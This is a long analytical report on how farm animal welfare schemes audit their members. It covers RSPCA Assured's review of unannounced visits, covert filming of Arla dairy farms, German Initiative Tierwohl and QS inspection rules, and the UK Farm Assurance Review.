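The counts also don't reflect severity. In 2024 the scheme had no formal grades for non-compliances, so a missing bale and a shed full of lame birds each counted as one. Crowe described most of the 294 as minor or administrative but gave no breakdown. A farm could have the same count at both visits even if it hid its one serious fault at the announced audit and left a trivial one visible.

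Assessors could wait up to about an hour for access and still count the visit as completed, which is long enough for staff to remove dead birds and open the popholes. Most farms may have let the assessor in within minutes, but the summary gives only the upper limit. Each assessor could easily have recorded the actual wait.

Farms that kept assessors out are also missing from the results. Most of the 25 failed visits were to sites without stock, so at most 12 can have failed over access. In the worst case, where all 12 had five or more non-compliances, the share of sites with that many would rise from 7% to about 12%. The true effect is probably much smaller. The practical objection to unannounced visits is also partly answered, because at most about one site in 20 turned the assessor away or took too long to open the gate.

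The season may have improved the farms' results. The Grocer reported that the review took place over the summer, when litter tends to be drier and animals spend more time outdoors, whereas announced audits run all year. Members also knew from June that the scheme was in trouble, and some may have tidied up in case they were visited.

### What equal counts can show about staging

The sample was large enough to reveal a big difference in total non-compliances, for example if announced audits had been finding only half as many. The published results suggest a standard deviation of roughly 2.3 non-compliances between sites, so the standard error of the average is 2.3/√200, or about 0.16. That puts the true average for all member sites between about 1.2 and 1.8.

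This counts against the suspicion that most members use the weeks before an audit to hide a large part of what is wrong. A farm cannot sell its lame animals or clean out a large shed once an unannounced assessor has arrived. If such preparation were common and effective, the unannounced visits should have found noticeably more problems, unless the shorter checklist cancelled out the difference.

A few farms that hide serious abuse would barely affect the average number of faults per visit. If 2% of farms each concealed two grave faults at announced audits, a sample of 200 would contain about four of them, and finding every hidden fault would raise the average by only 0.04. Those four reports would matter more than the other 196, but to find them someone would have to read each report and judge how serious its faults were.

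The average also would not reveal rare violence by staff. The detection formula shows that a visit of a few hours will probably miss it, with or without notice. If both kinds of visit miss the same problem, their counts will match.

RSPCA Assured could learn more from the 200 visits by comparing each site's results with those from its last announced audit, using only the standards that both visits covered. This would avoid comparing different farms with each other and remove much of the distortion caused by differences in the checklists. It would also show which farms did worse when the visit was unannounced, and on which standards.

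Crowe also compared the outside auditors with RSPCA Assured's own assessors. Both groups recorded similar numbers of non-compliances, so there is no sign that the scheme's staff are much more lenient with its members. However, the outside auditors made at most 100 of the visits, and with samples of that size a real difference of up to about 40% could be mistaken for chance.

### How the scheme and its critics read the review

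Chris Sherwood, the RSPCA's chief executive, told The Grocer that the findings were "definitive" and that the charity's evidence pointed to "a very different picture" from the one activists painted, though he accepted that no scheme could be completely foolproof. In its accounts, RSPCA Assured treats the review as a finding that there were no wider systemic problems. This goes further than Crowe, which wrote that the results "suggest" the current process is satisfactory.

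The RSPCA also argues that without the scheme, nobody would regularly check most of its members against anything stricter than the law. It cites a report that the state carries out welfare investigations on only 3% of farms. This is a good reason to keep inspecting farms, even if the audits are not very good. It does less to justify the label, because a shopper who pays extra for it relies on farms meeting the standards on ordinary days.

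Rose Patterson of Animal Rising welcomed the review before its results came out, but said the scheme's failure was already clear to anyone who had visited the farms. Critics who agree with her can accept all of Crowe's numbers, because an assessor's report describes a farm while an assessor is there, whereas the campaigners' film shows farms when people there thought nobody was watching. A random sample is still much better than film at showing how common bad conditions are. Crowe's visits are decent evidence that announced audits do not miss much of what an assessor could see on the day, but poor evidence about what happens when no assessor is there.

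Despite its result, Crowe supported the scheme's plan to make more unannounced visits, so that standards would hold throughout the year. Announced audits need notice mainly because they involve so many records. Crowe suggested that if members sent in their data separately, assessors could arrive without warning and spend their time on the animals. Lizzie Wilson, chief executive of the National Pig Association, told Farmers Weekly that such visits were a useful reminder to keep standards up at all times (*RSPCA to increase unannounced farm inspections*). She wanted their frequency to depend on risk. If the scheme judged risk by past audits, this could recreate the weakness in Red Tractor's regime.

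### What has changed since

The RSPCA accepted all 20 of Crowe's recommendations. Sherwood told The Grocer that visits would rise from one a year to three or four. According to RSPCA Assured's *Annual review 2024*, the scheme had 4,015 members in December 2024 and had carried out 3,965 assessments that year. Four visits to each member would mean about 16,000 a year.

Growth so far has been much slower. The Grocer reported that the number of visits rose by 14% in 2025. If the 2024 total is the right base, that is about 4,500 visits, or 1.1 per member. Neither year's total separates unannounced visits from booked ones. Even if every extra visit in 2025 was unannounced and went to a different farm, those visits would have reached about one member in seven. For 2026 there is a policy but no comparable total. RSPCA Assured's *Assessments* promises every member one assessment a year and says only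 that members "may also receive" unannounced spot checks.

Money is one likely reason for the slow growth. The scheme is funded by fees from its members and from companies that use its label, and in 2024 it spent £6.4 million, slightly more than it earned. It planned to increase its staff by 36%, far too little for four times as many visits. The scandal does not seem to have hurt its income, since licence fees rose from £4.3 million to £4.9 million that year.

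The annual assessment is still arranged in advance. According to Winspear's *Your RSPCA Assured assessment*, farms can cancel it with seven days' notice, and may have to pay £199 if they cancel later. A farm that needs another fortnight to prepare its sheds may therefore be able to postpone the assessment at little cost, as long as the new date falls before its certificate expires.

Crowe had asked for immediate escalation and sanctions when a farm refuses an unannounced visit. RSPCA Assured's *Reviews and sanctions*, a guide from October 2025, lists penalties from informal advice to permanent expulsion and says farms must pay for extra inspections. It does not mention refused entry, although the scheme could presumably punish a refusal as a breach of the membership agreement. A fixed penalty would be a better deterrent, because a farmer hiding serious welfare problems will turn the assessor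 away if the likely penalty is a warning. Red Tractor already suspends farms for refusing. The RSPCA Assured guide does now separate major non-compliances, those likely to cause fear, distress, pain, injury or disease, from minor ones.

Progress on cameras has also been slow. In November 2024 the RSPCA promised to explore body-worn cameras for assessors and more CCTV, and its *Trustees' Report and Accounts 2024* still describes it as studying whether they are feasible. A body camera lets a manager check an assessor's work but records the farm only during the visit, while CCTV in the sheds could also record what happens between visits.

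The scheme's experience with slaughterhouses suggests that CCTV alone is not enough. RSPCA Assured has required cameras in its members' slaughterhouses since 2011. In December 2024 Animal Rising published film from three slaughterhouses and a salmon harvesting station, and RSPCA Assured immediately suspended three of the sites, although some of the animals in the film were not part of the scheme. It later expelled one slaughterhouse and reinstated the other two, on condition that they accept six extra unannounced visits in a year and report welfare incidents from their CCTV every month. The monthly reports are a sensible addition, because cameras deter mistreatment only if someone watches the recordings. But the operators still identify the incidents themselves, and they have an obvious incentive to overlook some.

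### Two farms filmed in 2026

Campaigners have continued to film farms in the scheme. In November 2026 the vegan charity Viva! published an investigation based on covert cameras at Merri-Folde, a free-range egg farm and scheme member. Viva!'s *Investigation* (2026) presents the footage as a case against free-range egg production in general, so better audits would not satisfy the charity. Viva!'s *Investigation* of two other member farms, Kilforge and Lower Bellamore in Herefordshire, describes crowded hens with moderate to severe feather loss. If the hens were already in that condition when the assessor visited, the farms could not have hidden it even with notice, and the problem was the assessor's judgement or the standard itself. If the hens lost their feathers later in the year, a second visit might have found the problem, even if it was announced.

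Notice matters more in the case of an unnamed pig farm that RSPCA Assured described in February 2026. Within 24 hours of receiving secretly filmed footage, the scheme sent an investigator to the farm unannounced. The investigator found clean, active pigs with plenty of straw, according to RSPCA Assured's *Pig farm investigation* (2026). The Independent's *‘Outdoor-bred’ RSPCA Assured pigs found ‘suffering and lame’ in farm barns* (2026) appears to describe the same footage and names the company as Stockcroft Pigs. It reported a crowded hospital pen with little bedding, most of it heavily soiled. A former pig-industry vet who watched the footage saw advanced infections and prolonged discomfort.

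RSPCA Assured disputed parts of this. It said that the injured pigs were already being treated in the hospital pen, that some of the dark marks on the animals were identification ink, and that wood shavings under the straw made the floor look darker. These explanations are plausible, and injured pigs should be in a hospital pen. But they don't account for a shortage of clean bedding, and the scheme told the farm to keep its bedding topped up.

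The 24 hours began when the scheme received the footage, which may have been filmed well before that. Fresh straw can be laid quickly, so the clean pens are compatible with the film showing either usual conditions or one bad day.

RSPCA Assured still gave the farm a formal warning, because it had to be confident that members followed the standards "at all times". That was reasonable. If one of the Crowe review's random visits had fallen on the same day, the farm might well have been among the half of sites with no non-compliances. The scheme did not accept one clean unannounced visit as proof of how this farm treated its pigs on other days, and it should be equally cautious about the 100 or so clean visits in Crowe's sample.

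After the warning, the farm was due another unannounced visit within six months. Before the visit took place, the farm's producer group cancelled its membership, and RSPCA Assured lost its right to inspect.

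## The Arla dairy investigation of 2025–2026

On 1 November 2026 Animal Justice Project, the group that had filmed RSPCA Assured egg farms, released the results of a year's filming on dairy farms that supply Arla, Britain's largest dairy co-operative, which is owned by its farmers. Two days later Arla confirmed that some of the farms had fallen below its welfare standards and said it had stopped collecting their milk. All of these farms were supposed to meet both Arla's and Red Tractor's audited standards.

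### What the group filmed

Animal Justice Project investigated 16 farms in 13 English counties between October 2025 and September 2026, according to its report *The Big Milk Con*. The group filmed covertly at ten farms and visited the other six on Open Farm Sunday, when farms invite the public in. Farmers know the date of an open day long beforehand, so any fault on view was probably one they had not noticed, could not fix or thought normal. Only the covert footage can show what happens when nobody expects visitors.

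The group commissioned Jenny Mace, an animal welfare specialist, to assess the footage. She counted 360 incidents, including 50 cases of serious lameness, that she considered potential breaches of welfare law or of Arla's or Red Tractor's standards, according to FarmingUK's *Arla and Tesco suspend dairy farms after shocking welfare allegations* (2026). The footage also reportedly showed people kicking cows, hitting them with objects and dragging them across concrete. Montague's *Udder disgrace at Morrisons* (2026) reports that the incidents came from ten farms. The assessment is one expert's judgement, and no court or regulator has ruled on it.

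In one of the worst cases, the group says, workers at Longlands Farm in Derbyshire used a hoist attached to a vehicle to move a cow that could not stand, dragging her along the ground. The British Cattle Veterinary Association says hip hoists are for lifting cows, not moving them. The cow had wounds on her hips, knees and ankles, and others in her pen were also wounded. At a farm in Dorset, a dead calf lay in a wheelbarrow in the shed for at least three days.

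Other scenes show ordinary dairy practices. Farmers typically take calves from their mothers within 24 hours of birth, and the group filmed one being taken after 25 minutes. Arla (2025) promises only to follow national law on separation, which in some countries requires cow and calf to stay together for 12 hours. The group objects to these practices too, because it wants farmers to move out of dairy.

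### Which audits covered the farms

Arla requires its British members to meet Red Tractor's standards as well as those of its own programme, Arlagården. Arla (2021) sets out the programme's rules. An outside company, SGS, carries out the audits. A basic audit lasts between 90 minutes and two and a half hours. Thirty of the 117 points on the checklist concern animal welfare.

| Arla's name for the audit | Which farms get it | Notice |
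|---|---|---|
| Basic | All farms | Two weeks |
| Attention | Farms with poor milk tests, high death rates or a bad last audit | Two weeks |
| Spot check | Farms picked at random | 48 hours |
| Special attention | Farms named in a complaint or a media story | Sometimes very short |
| Re-opening | Farms whose milk Arla has stopped collecting | At least two working days |

A farm must have one of the first three types of audit at least every three years. Arla's "spot check" is a full audit with two days' notice, unlike Red Tractor's spot checks, which are unannounced. Arla (2023) kept the same notice periods. Only a special attention audit, which follows a complaint, might come without warning.

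The attention audits are better designed than their notice period suggests, because Arla chooses farms partly from laboratory tests of the milk and a year of herd deaths, and a farmer can do little to change either in the week before a visit. Red Tractor relies much more on past audits. But milk tests measure things like bacteria and signs of udder infection, and a worker kicking cows may not change the results.

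Supermarkets also run their own checks. Three of the filmed farms supply Tesco, which told Montague that it independently audits all its own-brand suppliers. Two supply Morrisons, which says welfare is an audited part of its supplier agreements.

The published accounts don't give the date or findings of the last audit at any of the 16 farms, or whether it was unannounced. As a rough guess from the audit cycles, about three of the ten covertly filmed farms would have had an Arla audit over a year of filming, and at least six or seven would have had a routine Red Tractor visit, since Red Tractor's longest cycle is 18 months. Most of these visits were probably announced in advance. If an assessor passed one of the farms in a month when it was being filmed, comparing the audit result with the footage would be at least as informative as the comparison at Rosebury. Arla and Red Tractor could show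 whether this happened by publishing the audit dates.

Red Tractor has agreed with the Food Standards Agency (2024) that audits should be unannounced "as far as possible", and that short notice means 24 hours where possible. Its usual notice of up to 28 days is hard to reconcile with this, unless "as far as possible" is interpreted very loosely.

Claire Palmer, who runs Animal Justice Project, also criticised Arla's threshold for a mobility problem. Arla stated in its 2025 annual report that 99.8% of audited farms had "no major mobility issues". According to Palmer, a farm has a major issue only if more than 15% of its cows are lame. By that definition, a farm with 200 cows could have 30 lame ones and still be among the 99.8%, which shoppers would probably not guess from the figure. Mace counted fifty seriously lame cows on ten farms, an average of five per farm, so that count and Arla's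 percentage could both be accurate.

### How Arla, the supermarkets and Red Tractor responded

*Arla launches probe into dairy welfare allegations* (Case, 2026) reported on the morning of 3 November that Arla had opened an urgent investigation. Later that day Arla confirmed unacceptable behaviour and said it had suspended milk collection from "a number of the farms involved". It put those farms on corrective plans with extra training. It announced yearly training in animal handling for all farm staff, tighter limits on some handling practices and equipment, and more unannounced audits.

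FarmingUK reports that Arla has not disclosed how many farms it suspended, for how long, or what the farmers will lose. Arla's promise of more unannounced audits is also hard to assess without knowing how many it carried out before. The 2021 and 2023 rules do not include routine audits without notice. Either Arla introduced them later, or it is counting audits with 48 hours' notice as unannounced, which would give farms time to prepare.

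Suspension is a serious penalty because cows still need milking while collections are stopped, and Arla's rules forbid farmers from storing that milk in the tank. A stoppage lasts at least four days. Lowfields Farm, which Animal Justice Project had exposed in 2025, produced about 273,000 litres a week, according to Farmers Weekly's *Arla suspends farmer after abuse footage from dairy farm*. A farm of that size would lose about 156,000 litres in a four-day stoppage.

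Reinstatement is much easier on the farmer. Under the 2021 rules, a suspended farmer tells Arla when the farm is ready, and the auditor visits after giving at least two working days' notice. A farm that lost its buyer because of how workers behaved when they thought nobody was watching could therefore regain it by passing an audit arranged in advance. Arla says it will monitor the suspended farms closely, so it may be requiring more than the 2021 rules do.

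Arla also assessed other farms in the investigation, about which there were no specific concerns, and found no handling problems. This is weak evidence in their favour, because farmers who had just seen their names in the press would have been very careful around an assessor.

Animal Justice Project does not trust Arla to investigate its own members. The group says some owners of the filmed farms hold senior positions in the co-operative, including at least one board director. SGS's role in the audits only partly addresses this concern, because Arla decides what happens after a serious failure. The group asked the supermarkets to commission an independent inquiry and to require cameras on farms. Its *For Ella*, named after the injured cow, asks Arla to drop the Derbyshire farm permanently.

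Tesco suspended the farms in its supply chain while it investigated. Morrisons called the footage "deeply concerning" but said it would wait for Arla's findings. Red Tractor objected to the use of edited footage and asked when and where the group had filmed each incident. It had been consulting since September, before the film came out, on a code of conduct for handling dairy cattle, as part of a package that would cut its dairy requirements by a quarter.

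Roffe (2026), in *Carlton dairy farm "devastated" by inclusion in undercover animal welfare exposé*, reported that Church Farm in Carlton, Bedfordshire, one of the two farms linked to Morrisons, was "devastated" to be included and raised serious safety concerns. Farms in this position can reasonably complain that the headlines gave one total for all of them, because a farm with two minor incidents would get much the same publicity as one with a hundred serious ones.

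### What covert film can prove

Red Tractor was right to ask for dates and places. With the full recording, an assessor could identify the worker, look up the cow's medicine records and find out whether a vet had seen her, which a short clip does not allow. Andrew Knight, the veterinary professor who had also reviewed the Rosebury footage, told Montague that injured cows were "apparently" without veterinary assessment and nursing. He was right to qualify this, because footage from the shed would not show whether someone had phoned a vet.

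Editing can't explain everything, though. Two days after the release, Arla confirmed unacceptable behaviour at some of the farms, despite having strong reasons to defend its members. The argument over editing at those farms is mostly about how bad the behaviour was. Red Tractor's questions still need answers for any farm where Arla has confirmed nothing.

Covert film is most useful for recording how people treat animals when they believe no inspector is present. Even an unannounced audit can't do this, because workers can see the assessor. Whether an audit is announced matters more for the dead calf, as it did for the dead piglets at Rosebury. The calf lay in the shed for three days, and an unannounced assessor might well have found it. An assessor who watched the herd walk would find much of the lameness even at an announced audit, so covert film was not needed to discover it. Arla could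 have found it by auditing more often and setting a stricter threshold.

In an earlier case in Wales, filming and an audit produced very different evidence. Viva! recorded more than 240 hours of footage at Tafarn Y Bugail, a dairy farm with 500 cows, between February and June 2023. According to FoodBev, the charity counted workers hitting the cows an average of 75 times per milking. After the filming, a Red Tractor spot audit and a review by First Milk, which bought the farm's milk, found "nothing to suggest a systemic issue at the farm", according to Viva!'s *Dairy*. First Milk dropped the farm anyway. If the count is right, hitting cows was a routine part of milking there, and therefore a systemic problem. An assessor in the parlour would have been unlikely to see it, particularly once everyone knew about the film.

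Covert investigations can also delay publication, a drawback that campaigners rarely discuss. Animal Justice Project began filming in October 2025 and published 13 months later. A long investigation makes a stronger case, but if the group told nobody about the early incidents, the animals had to wait for help. The delay also makes the film harder to check. Arla asks its members in a survey whether they have CCTV in the parlour or calving pen and keep the recordings for 30 days. By the time the film came out, a farm that kept recordings for no more than 30 days would have had none from the previous autumn to confirm or rebut the group's account.

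### Why it cannot give the rate of abuse

Animal Justice Project writes that after Lowfields it knew the farm "wasn't an exception" and "set out to prove it". The new film shows that Lowfields was not the only Arla farm with serious failings, and Arla has admitted this. A different kind of evidence is needed to support the group's broader claim that the same violations occur nationwide.

How much the covert footage reveals about Arla's roughly 2,000 British farms depends heavily on how the group chose the ten it filmed. If all ten had serious abuse and the group had drawn them at random, one could be fairly confident that at least 74% of Arla's British farms had serious abuse. If the true share were p, the chance of finding abuse at all ten would be about p^10, which falls below 5% once p is under 0.74. If the group instead chose the ten because of tip-offs, the same footage would prove abuse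 at only 0.5% of the farms and provide very little evidence about the rest.

Nothing suggests that the group chose the farms at random, and campaigners have reason to film where they expect to find problems. But they may also pick farms because the sheds are easy to reach, and such farms could be fairly typical. It would help to know whether the group left out any farms because the footage was unremarkable.

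The total of 360 incidents also comes without the recording time or number of animals needed to turn it into a rate. If the group recorded 240 hours at each of the ten farms, as Viva! did at one, there would be one incident every six or seven hours. If it recorded only 24 hours at each, there would be one every 40 minutes. Viva!'s figure of 75 blows per milking is more useful because it is a rate, but it covers only one farm, and it holds there only if the charity counted every milking it recorded and not just the violent ones.

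Arla's audits cannot provide the missing figure either, because they measure lameness and dirt much better than they measure how staff behave. A random sample of farms, like the one Crowe used for RSPCA Assured, would avoid selection bias, but workers could still behave better than usual in front of an assessor. Arla could start with the CCTV its members already have, by paying an outside vet to watch randomly chosen hours from randomly chosen farms. Staff who know about the cameras would probably behave better than staff who don't, so the result would be a minimum estimate.

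## Schemes in which unannounced visits are routine

Red Tractor and Arla mostly reserve unannounced visits for farms already under suspicion. Initiative Tierwohl, a German animal-welfare scheme set up by farming, meat and retail businesses, makes an unannounced visit once a year to every pig and poultry farm in the scheme, however good its record. It had 13,300 farms in August 2025, according to its *Facts and figures* (2025), which makes it large enough to be a fair test of whether routine unannounced visits are practical. It should also show whether these visits prevent the problems campaigners keep filming, but there is much less published evidence on that.

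### The German rules

Initiative Tierwohl (2024) sets out the rules that apply to pig and poultry farms from January 2025. Each farm has a yearly programme audit, which covers all the standards and the records, and a yearly "stock check", which concentrates on the animals. QS, a broader German scheme that also covers food safety, runs the inspection system for Initiative Tierwohl. QS also has its own farm audits, described in its *Leitfaden Zertifizierung* (2026).

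| Visit | How often | Most notice allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative Tierwohl programme audit | Yearly | 24 hours |
| Initiative Tierwohl stock check | Yearly | None |
| QS system audit, pigs and cattle | Every one to three years, depending on the last result | 48 hours |
| QS spot audit | 10% of pig and cattle sites a year, and half of the poultry sites registered for it | 24 hours |
| QS special audit | When QS suspects a problem | Usually none |

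Both schemes describe visits as "unannounced" even when farmers get short notice. QS applies the term to every pig and cattle audit, although the certification body may phone two working days ahead, which can mean three days or more over a weekend. The stock check is the only routine visit in the table that comes with no warning. Even so, 24 or 48 hours is short notice for farm assurance. The German dairy scheme QM-Milch has only now cut its maximum notice from three weeks to one, according to its *QM Standard 2026* (2026).

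Initiative Tierwohl also tries to prevent farms from learning about an audit indirectly. German farms usually join through a coordinator, a business that enrols groups of farms and hires the certification body for them. The certification body must not tell the coordinator about a programme audit before it tells the farm. An assessor may combine the audit with one for another scheme only if every part of the visit follows the same rule, so that an audit booked for one label can't reveal the date of the other.

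Farms can still partly predict when routine visits will come. Each farm has one stock check per calendar year, at least three months from any other audit. A pig farm that has its programme audit in February and its stock check in June can therefore be fairly sure that no routine visit will come before January. A small chance of a second stock check would remove that certainty at little cost.

The scheme inspects cattle farms less often. In the programme that ran from 2022 to 2024 they had a stock check every year, but in 2026 only a third of them, chosen by the certification body, will have one (Initiative Tierwohl, 2025). The scheme's general statement that it inspects every farm twice a year is therefore not true of cattle farms.

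QS visits good farms much less often than Red Tractor does. A pig farm with the best rating has a system audit every three years and, if the 10% sample were random, would have a spot audit every ten years on average, for a combined average of one visit every 2.3 years. But the certification body picks the sample by risk, based on factors such as farm size and past results, so a farm with a clean record should expect even fewer visits.

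QS monitors what slaughterhouses find in each farm's pigs. If the findings are bad enough that the farm must take advice, an assessor has to carry out a spot audit of the animals' health within three months, or QS stops the farm supplying the scheme. A farmer can't avoid this trigger by preparing well for audits, because the farm would still send its sick pigs to slaughter and the findings would prompt another visit.

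### Refusing entry, and failing

A farmer needs a good reason to turn an assessor away. If the certification body rejects the reason, both schemes record a "general K.O.", which fails the whole audit. The farm can then lose its right to supply the scheme, face a contractual penalty, or both. QS assessors can also record a general K.O. if a farmer won't let them photograph a serious non-compliance. If the certification body accepts the reason, Initiative Tierwohl counts the stock check as a failed attempt, and a second failed attempt blocks the site until a check succeeds.

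Refusing an audit therefore has about the same consequences as failing one. This is sensible, because a lighter penalty for refusing would attract the farms with most to hide. But under QS, a farm that fails has up to six weeks to pass another audit, and the certification body may announce that one. A farmer with a shed full of lame pigs could refuse the short-notice audit, accept the failure and any penalty, and then clean up for a visit with a known date. Neither scheme's rules on unannounced visits limit how long a farm can keep the auditor waiting, so a farmer could also stall instead of refusing outright.

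Initiative Tierwohl is stricter about ordinary non-compliances than Red Tractor, which usually allows 28 days to correct them. A farm that has agreed to correct something cannot supply the scheme until the certification body confirms the correction. Many of the welfare standards allow no partial mark, and a farm that misses one fails. Even a first offence therefore costs the farm money, which gives surprise visits some deterrent effect.

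A farm blocked from selling under the Initiative Tierwohl label mainly loses the premium. For beef cattle, the recommended premium is 10.7 cents per kilogram of slaughter weight, or about €43 on a 400 kg carcass. A British dairy farm has more to lose, because it may have no buyer without Red Tractor certification.

### What the German figures show

Initiative Tierwohl's early results came mostly from visits with some warning. At the first audits, in 2015, 125 of 2,121 pig sites (about 6%) failed, according to Initiative Tierwohl (2015). Initiative Tierwohl (2019) reports that farms passed 97% of the 8,368 checks made in the scheme's first two years. The yearly unannounced check started only in 2017, so these figures are a baseline for judging it and provide little evidence of its effect.

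The scheme must by now hold excellent evidence on how notice affects audit results. Every pig and poultry farm has one visit a year with up to a day's warning and one with none, and both cover the standards on animals. Comparing each farm's two results on those standards alone would avoid the mismatched checklists that undermined the comparison in Crowe's review of RSPCA Assured, and would cover thousands of farms instead of 200. The overall pass rate doesn't show the effect of notice because it combines both kinds of visit.

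QS has published something closer to a comparison. QS's *Überblick Audits 2019* (2020) gives failure rates for three groups of farm visits:

| Farm visits in 2019 | Number | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| System and spot audits | 23,805 | 360 (1.5%) |
| Additional sample audits | 361 | 40 (11.1%) |
| Additional special audits | 104 | 27 (26.0%) |

Special audits go to farms that somebody already suspects, so a high failure rate is expected. QS orders sample audits itself to find out whether farms keep to the rules between regular audits, and a QS statement from 2014, reposted in yumda's *Sample audits in the QS scheme*, describes them as random. Farms failed them seven times as often as they failed regular audits. With 361 sample audits, the true failure rate very probably lies between 8% and 15%, so chance can't explain the gap. Sample audits had the higher failure rate in every sector: 14.0%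 against 1.5% on pig farms, 10.1% against 1.7% on cattle farms and 4.8% against 0.7% on poultry farms, although the poultry figure rests on three failures.

The difference in notice looks too small for surprise to explain most of the gap. Under the current rules, a pig farm can have 48 hours' warning of a system audit and 24 hours' warning of a sample audit. This assumes the 2019 rules were similar.

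The two kinds of visit also differ in who orders them. QS commissions the sample audits, whereas the coordinator or the farm commissions the regular ones, and the assessor at a sample audit may not be the one who did the farm's last system audit. An assessor with no regular customer to keep may be harsher, but Crowe's outside auditors recorded about as many non-compliances as RSPCA Assured's own staff. QS may also have steered its "random" sample towards riskier farms, which would inflate the rate. A mixture of riskier farms and more independent assessors seems the most likely explanation. If the sample really was random, though, the regular audits were missing most of the farms that should have failed, and shorter notice alone would not have fixed that.

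The published results stop short of settling it. QS (2025) lists 20,959 farm audits for 2025, by species, without the number that failed.

The 27 failed special audits are relevant to the critics' case because they show that serious faults persisted on some farms even though the scheme's ordinary visits came with little warning. They don't establish how common such farms were, or what a visit with no warning would have prevented.

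A yearly stock check would have had a clear advantage over Red Tractor's regime at Rosebury Farm because an assessor would have come without warning at some point in the year, even if the July audit had been spotless. The assessor might well have found dead piglets on the floor, but would probably have missed the blows. Routine surprise visits are therefore a good response to complaints about bedding, dead animals and closed popholes, but a poor way to deal with complaints about cruelty.

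### Eggs in Britain, and two schemes further away

The Lion code, the British Egg Industry Council's food-safety scheme, requires yearly audits of laying farms, and a minimum share of them must be unannounced, according to Poultry News. The article does not give that share, the notice allowed or the penalty for refusing. An audit takes two or three hours and covers housing and welfare as well as salmonella control. The same article calls RSPCA Assured's yearly inspection unannounced, which contradicts that scheme's own guidance, so its account of the Lion code may also contain errors.

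In the article, Gwenda Wozencroft, who advises egg farmers for a feed company, tells them to maintain "audit fitness" instead of spending days on a backlog before each visit. This is the effect unannounced visits are meant to have, at least on paperwork. She also recommends clean sheds and regular walks to look for dead birds and broken equipment, which help the hens whether or not an auditor comes.

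In New Zealand, the animal charity SPCA runs a label that requires up to four audits a year, at least half of them unannounced. SPCA Certified's *Animal welfare assurance through auditing* explains that "unannounced" can mean a call late on the day before or 30 minutes' notice. Half an hour gives a farmer far less time to prepare, enough to pick up dead birds and open the popholes but little more.

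A visit with half an hour's notice may work as well as one with no notice. A New Zealand assessor who phones from down the road and walks straight in gives the farm less time to prepare than one of Crowe's assessors who waited an hour at the gate. The important measure is the total time between the farm's first hint of a visit and the assessor's first look at the animals. A scheme that recorded this time could stop arguing over which visits count as "unannounced".

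The number of visits also matters. If a farm's litter is wet on 30% of days and two of its four annual audits are truly unannounced, the chance that at least one of those two finds wet litter is 51%, against 30% for a single German stock check. If the farm gets a call the evening before each of the two visits, the chance could fall close to zero. Neither of the scheme's two public accounts of its audits breaks down the results by type of visit or lists a penalty for refusing a visit.

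The Australian scheme RSPCA Certified, long known as RSPCA Approved, is harder to classify. Farms have two to four assessments in their first year. Those with consistently good results may drop to one a year "with additional unscheduled assessments", according to RSPCA Australia's *Spotlight on our RSPCA Assessors* (2026). Making extra visits to good performers is the reverse of Red Tractor's approach and fits the idea of routine unannounced visits. But an unscheduled visit can still be announced by phone beforehand. RSPCA Australia does not say there how much warning a farm gets or what share of visits is unscheduled, so on that evidence the scheme doesn't yet qualify as one in which unannounced visits are routine.

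### Absent farmers, disease, paperwork and cost

The most common objection to surprise visits is that nobody will be at home. For programme audits, the German scheme uses the 24-hour call, which reduces the surprise but makes sure that somebody who can answer questions is there. For stock checks, the assessor tries to reach the contacts listed in the scheme's database. If none can be reached, or if the sheds are empty, the visit does not count against the farm.

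That is fair to a part-time farmer with another job, but it also lets a dishonest one ignore the phone. Ignoring it only delays the audit, because Initiative Tierwohl can block a farm whose audit is overdue. Instructions from Initiative Tierwohl (2026) show that assessors record failed attempts at stock checks in the database, so the scheme could publish how often unannounced trips are wasted. That figure would help the British debate more than further opinions about whether farmers are home on weekdays.

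Disease control mainly affects the assessor's schedule. In SPCA Certified's *Animal Welfare Auditing*, an assessor called Olivia lists "biosecurity stand-down requirements", the waiting periods between one farm and the next, among the things that limit when she can visit. She can observe these waiting periods without giving the farm notice.

Records kept elsewhere are easy to deal with if the scheme checks them separately from the animals. Stock checks and QS spot audits cover mainly the sheds, and assessors in New Zealand read less paperwork at an unannounced visit than at the annual one. If a document is missing at an Initiative Tierwohl audit, the farmer has up to three days to send it without losing marks, provided the farmer can plausibly show that it already existed. This does not apply to the most serious criteria or to figures for poultry space. These exceptions are sensible, because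 three days is long enough to invent a record. A similar allowance for late documents might have prevented some of the non-compliances at the salmon farms in Crowe's review.

Initiative Tierwohl ordered and paid for the stock checks in its 2022–2024 cattle programme (Initiative Tierwohl, 2022), and QS has paid for its own sample audits. Red Tractor charges the farm for a spot check, which is defensible when the farm's poor results caused the visit but would be much harder to defend for a surprise visit to a farm that had done nothing wrong.

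A scheme could help pay for unannounced visits by saving on booked ones, as the next German rules for cattle suggest. Initiative Tierwohl's *Inspection System for Cattle Production and Dairy Cattle Programs* (2026) sets minimum requirements, from January 2028, for including cattle programmes in Haltungsform, the German system for labelling how farm animals are kept. Each farm will have two programme audits and two completely unannounced stock checks every three years. Beef programmes must also carry out extra stock checks each year, equal in number to 10% of their farms, giving priority to farms with worrying health data or antibiotic use. For dairy programmes, the figure is 10% or 15%, depending on whether the farms take part in a health-monitoring scheme.

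Beef farms will get about 1.4 visits a year, about as many as Initiative Tierwohl's cattle farms get in 2026. Slightly more than half will be unannounced, compared with a quarter now. In exchange, farms can have up to a week's notice of the programme audit, which matters less once another assessor may arrive at any time.

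## The UK Farm Assurance Review and the case for booked visits

British farming bodies want fewer audits and more help for farmers before each one. The UK Farm Assurance Review, published on 20 January 2025, set out their case most fully. It recommended that certification bodies keep contacting farmers before they visit, which is hard to combine with unannounced audits.

### What the Review asked for

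The farming unions and AHDB commissioned the Review in 2024 after a backlash against Red Tractor's planned environmental module. Four independent commissioners, led by David Llewellyn, spent nine months on it and covered 12 schemes. Farmers Weekly's *Review calls for ‘reset’ of UK farm assurance* reports that many farmers described audits as stressful and high-pressure. Llewellyn told Farmers Guardian that many felt they lived in "a permanent state of jeopardy". In the Review's online survey, 42% of farmers agreed that farm assurance was essential and 45% said it was not. Pig farmers were more supportive than most, but Pig World reports that their biggest complaint was the burden of inspections, especially on farms that also answer to RSPCA Assured and retailers.

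The commissioners wanted fewer, simpler and more consistent audits. AHDB's *Detailed Recommendations* reproduces their proposals that schemes base the timing and content of visits on a farm's previous results and visit consistently compliant farms less often. Under these proposals, the certification body must "continue, as currently expected, to contact the farmer" before each audit, agree a plan for the visit and answer questions, in a supportive way that reduces stress. An assessor who can't keep to the agreed timing must explain why in writing.

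Schemes should also tell each farm which areas its future visits will focus on. A farm that hides problems from assessors could find this more useful than knowing the date. A manager who knows that the assessor will concentrate on lameness can send away the lamest cows and leave everything else as it is.

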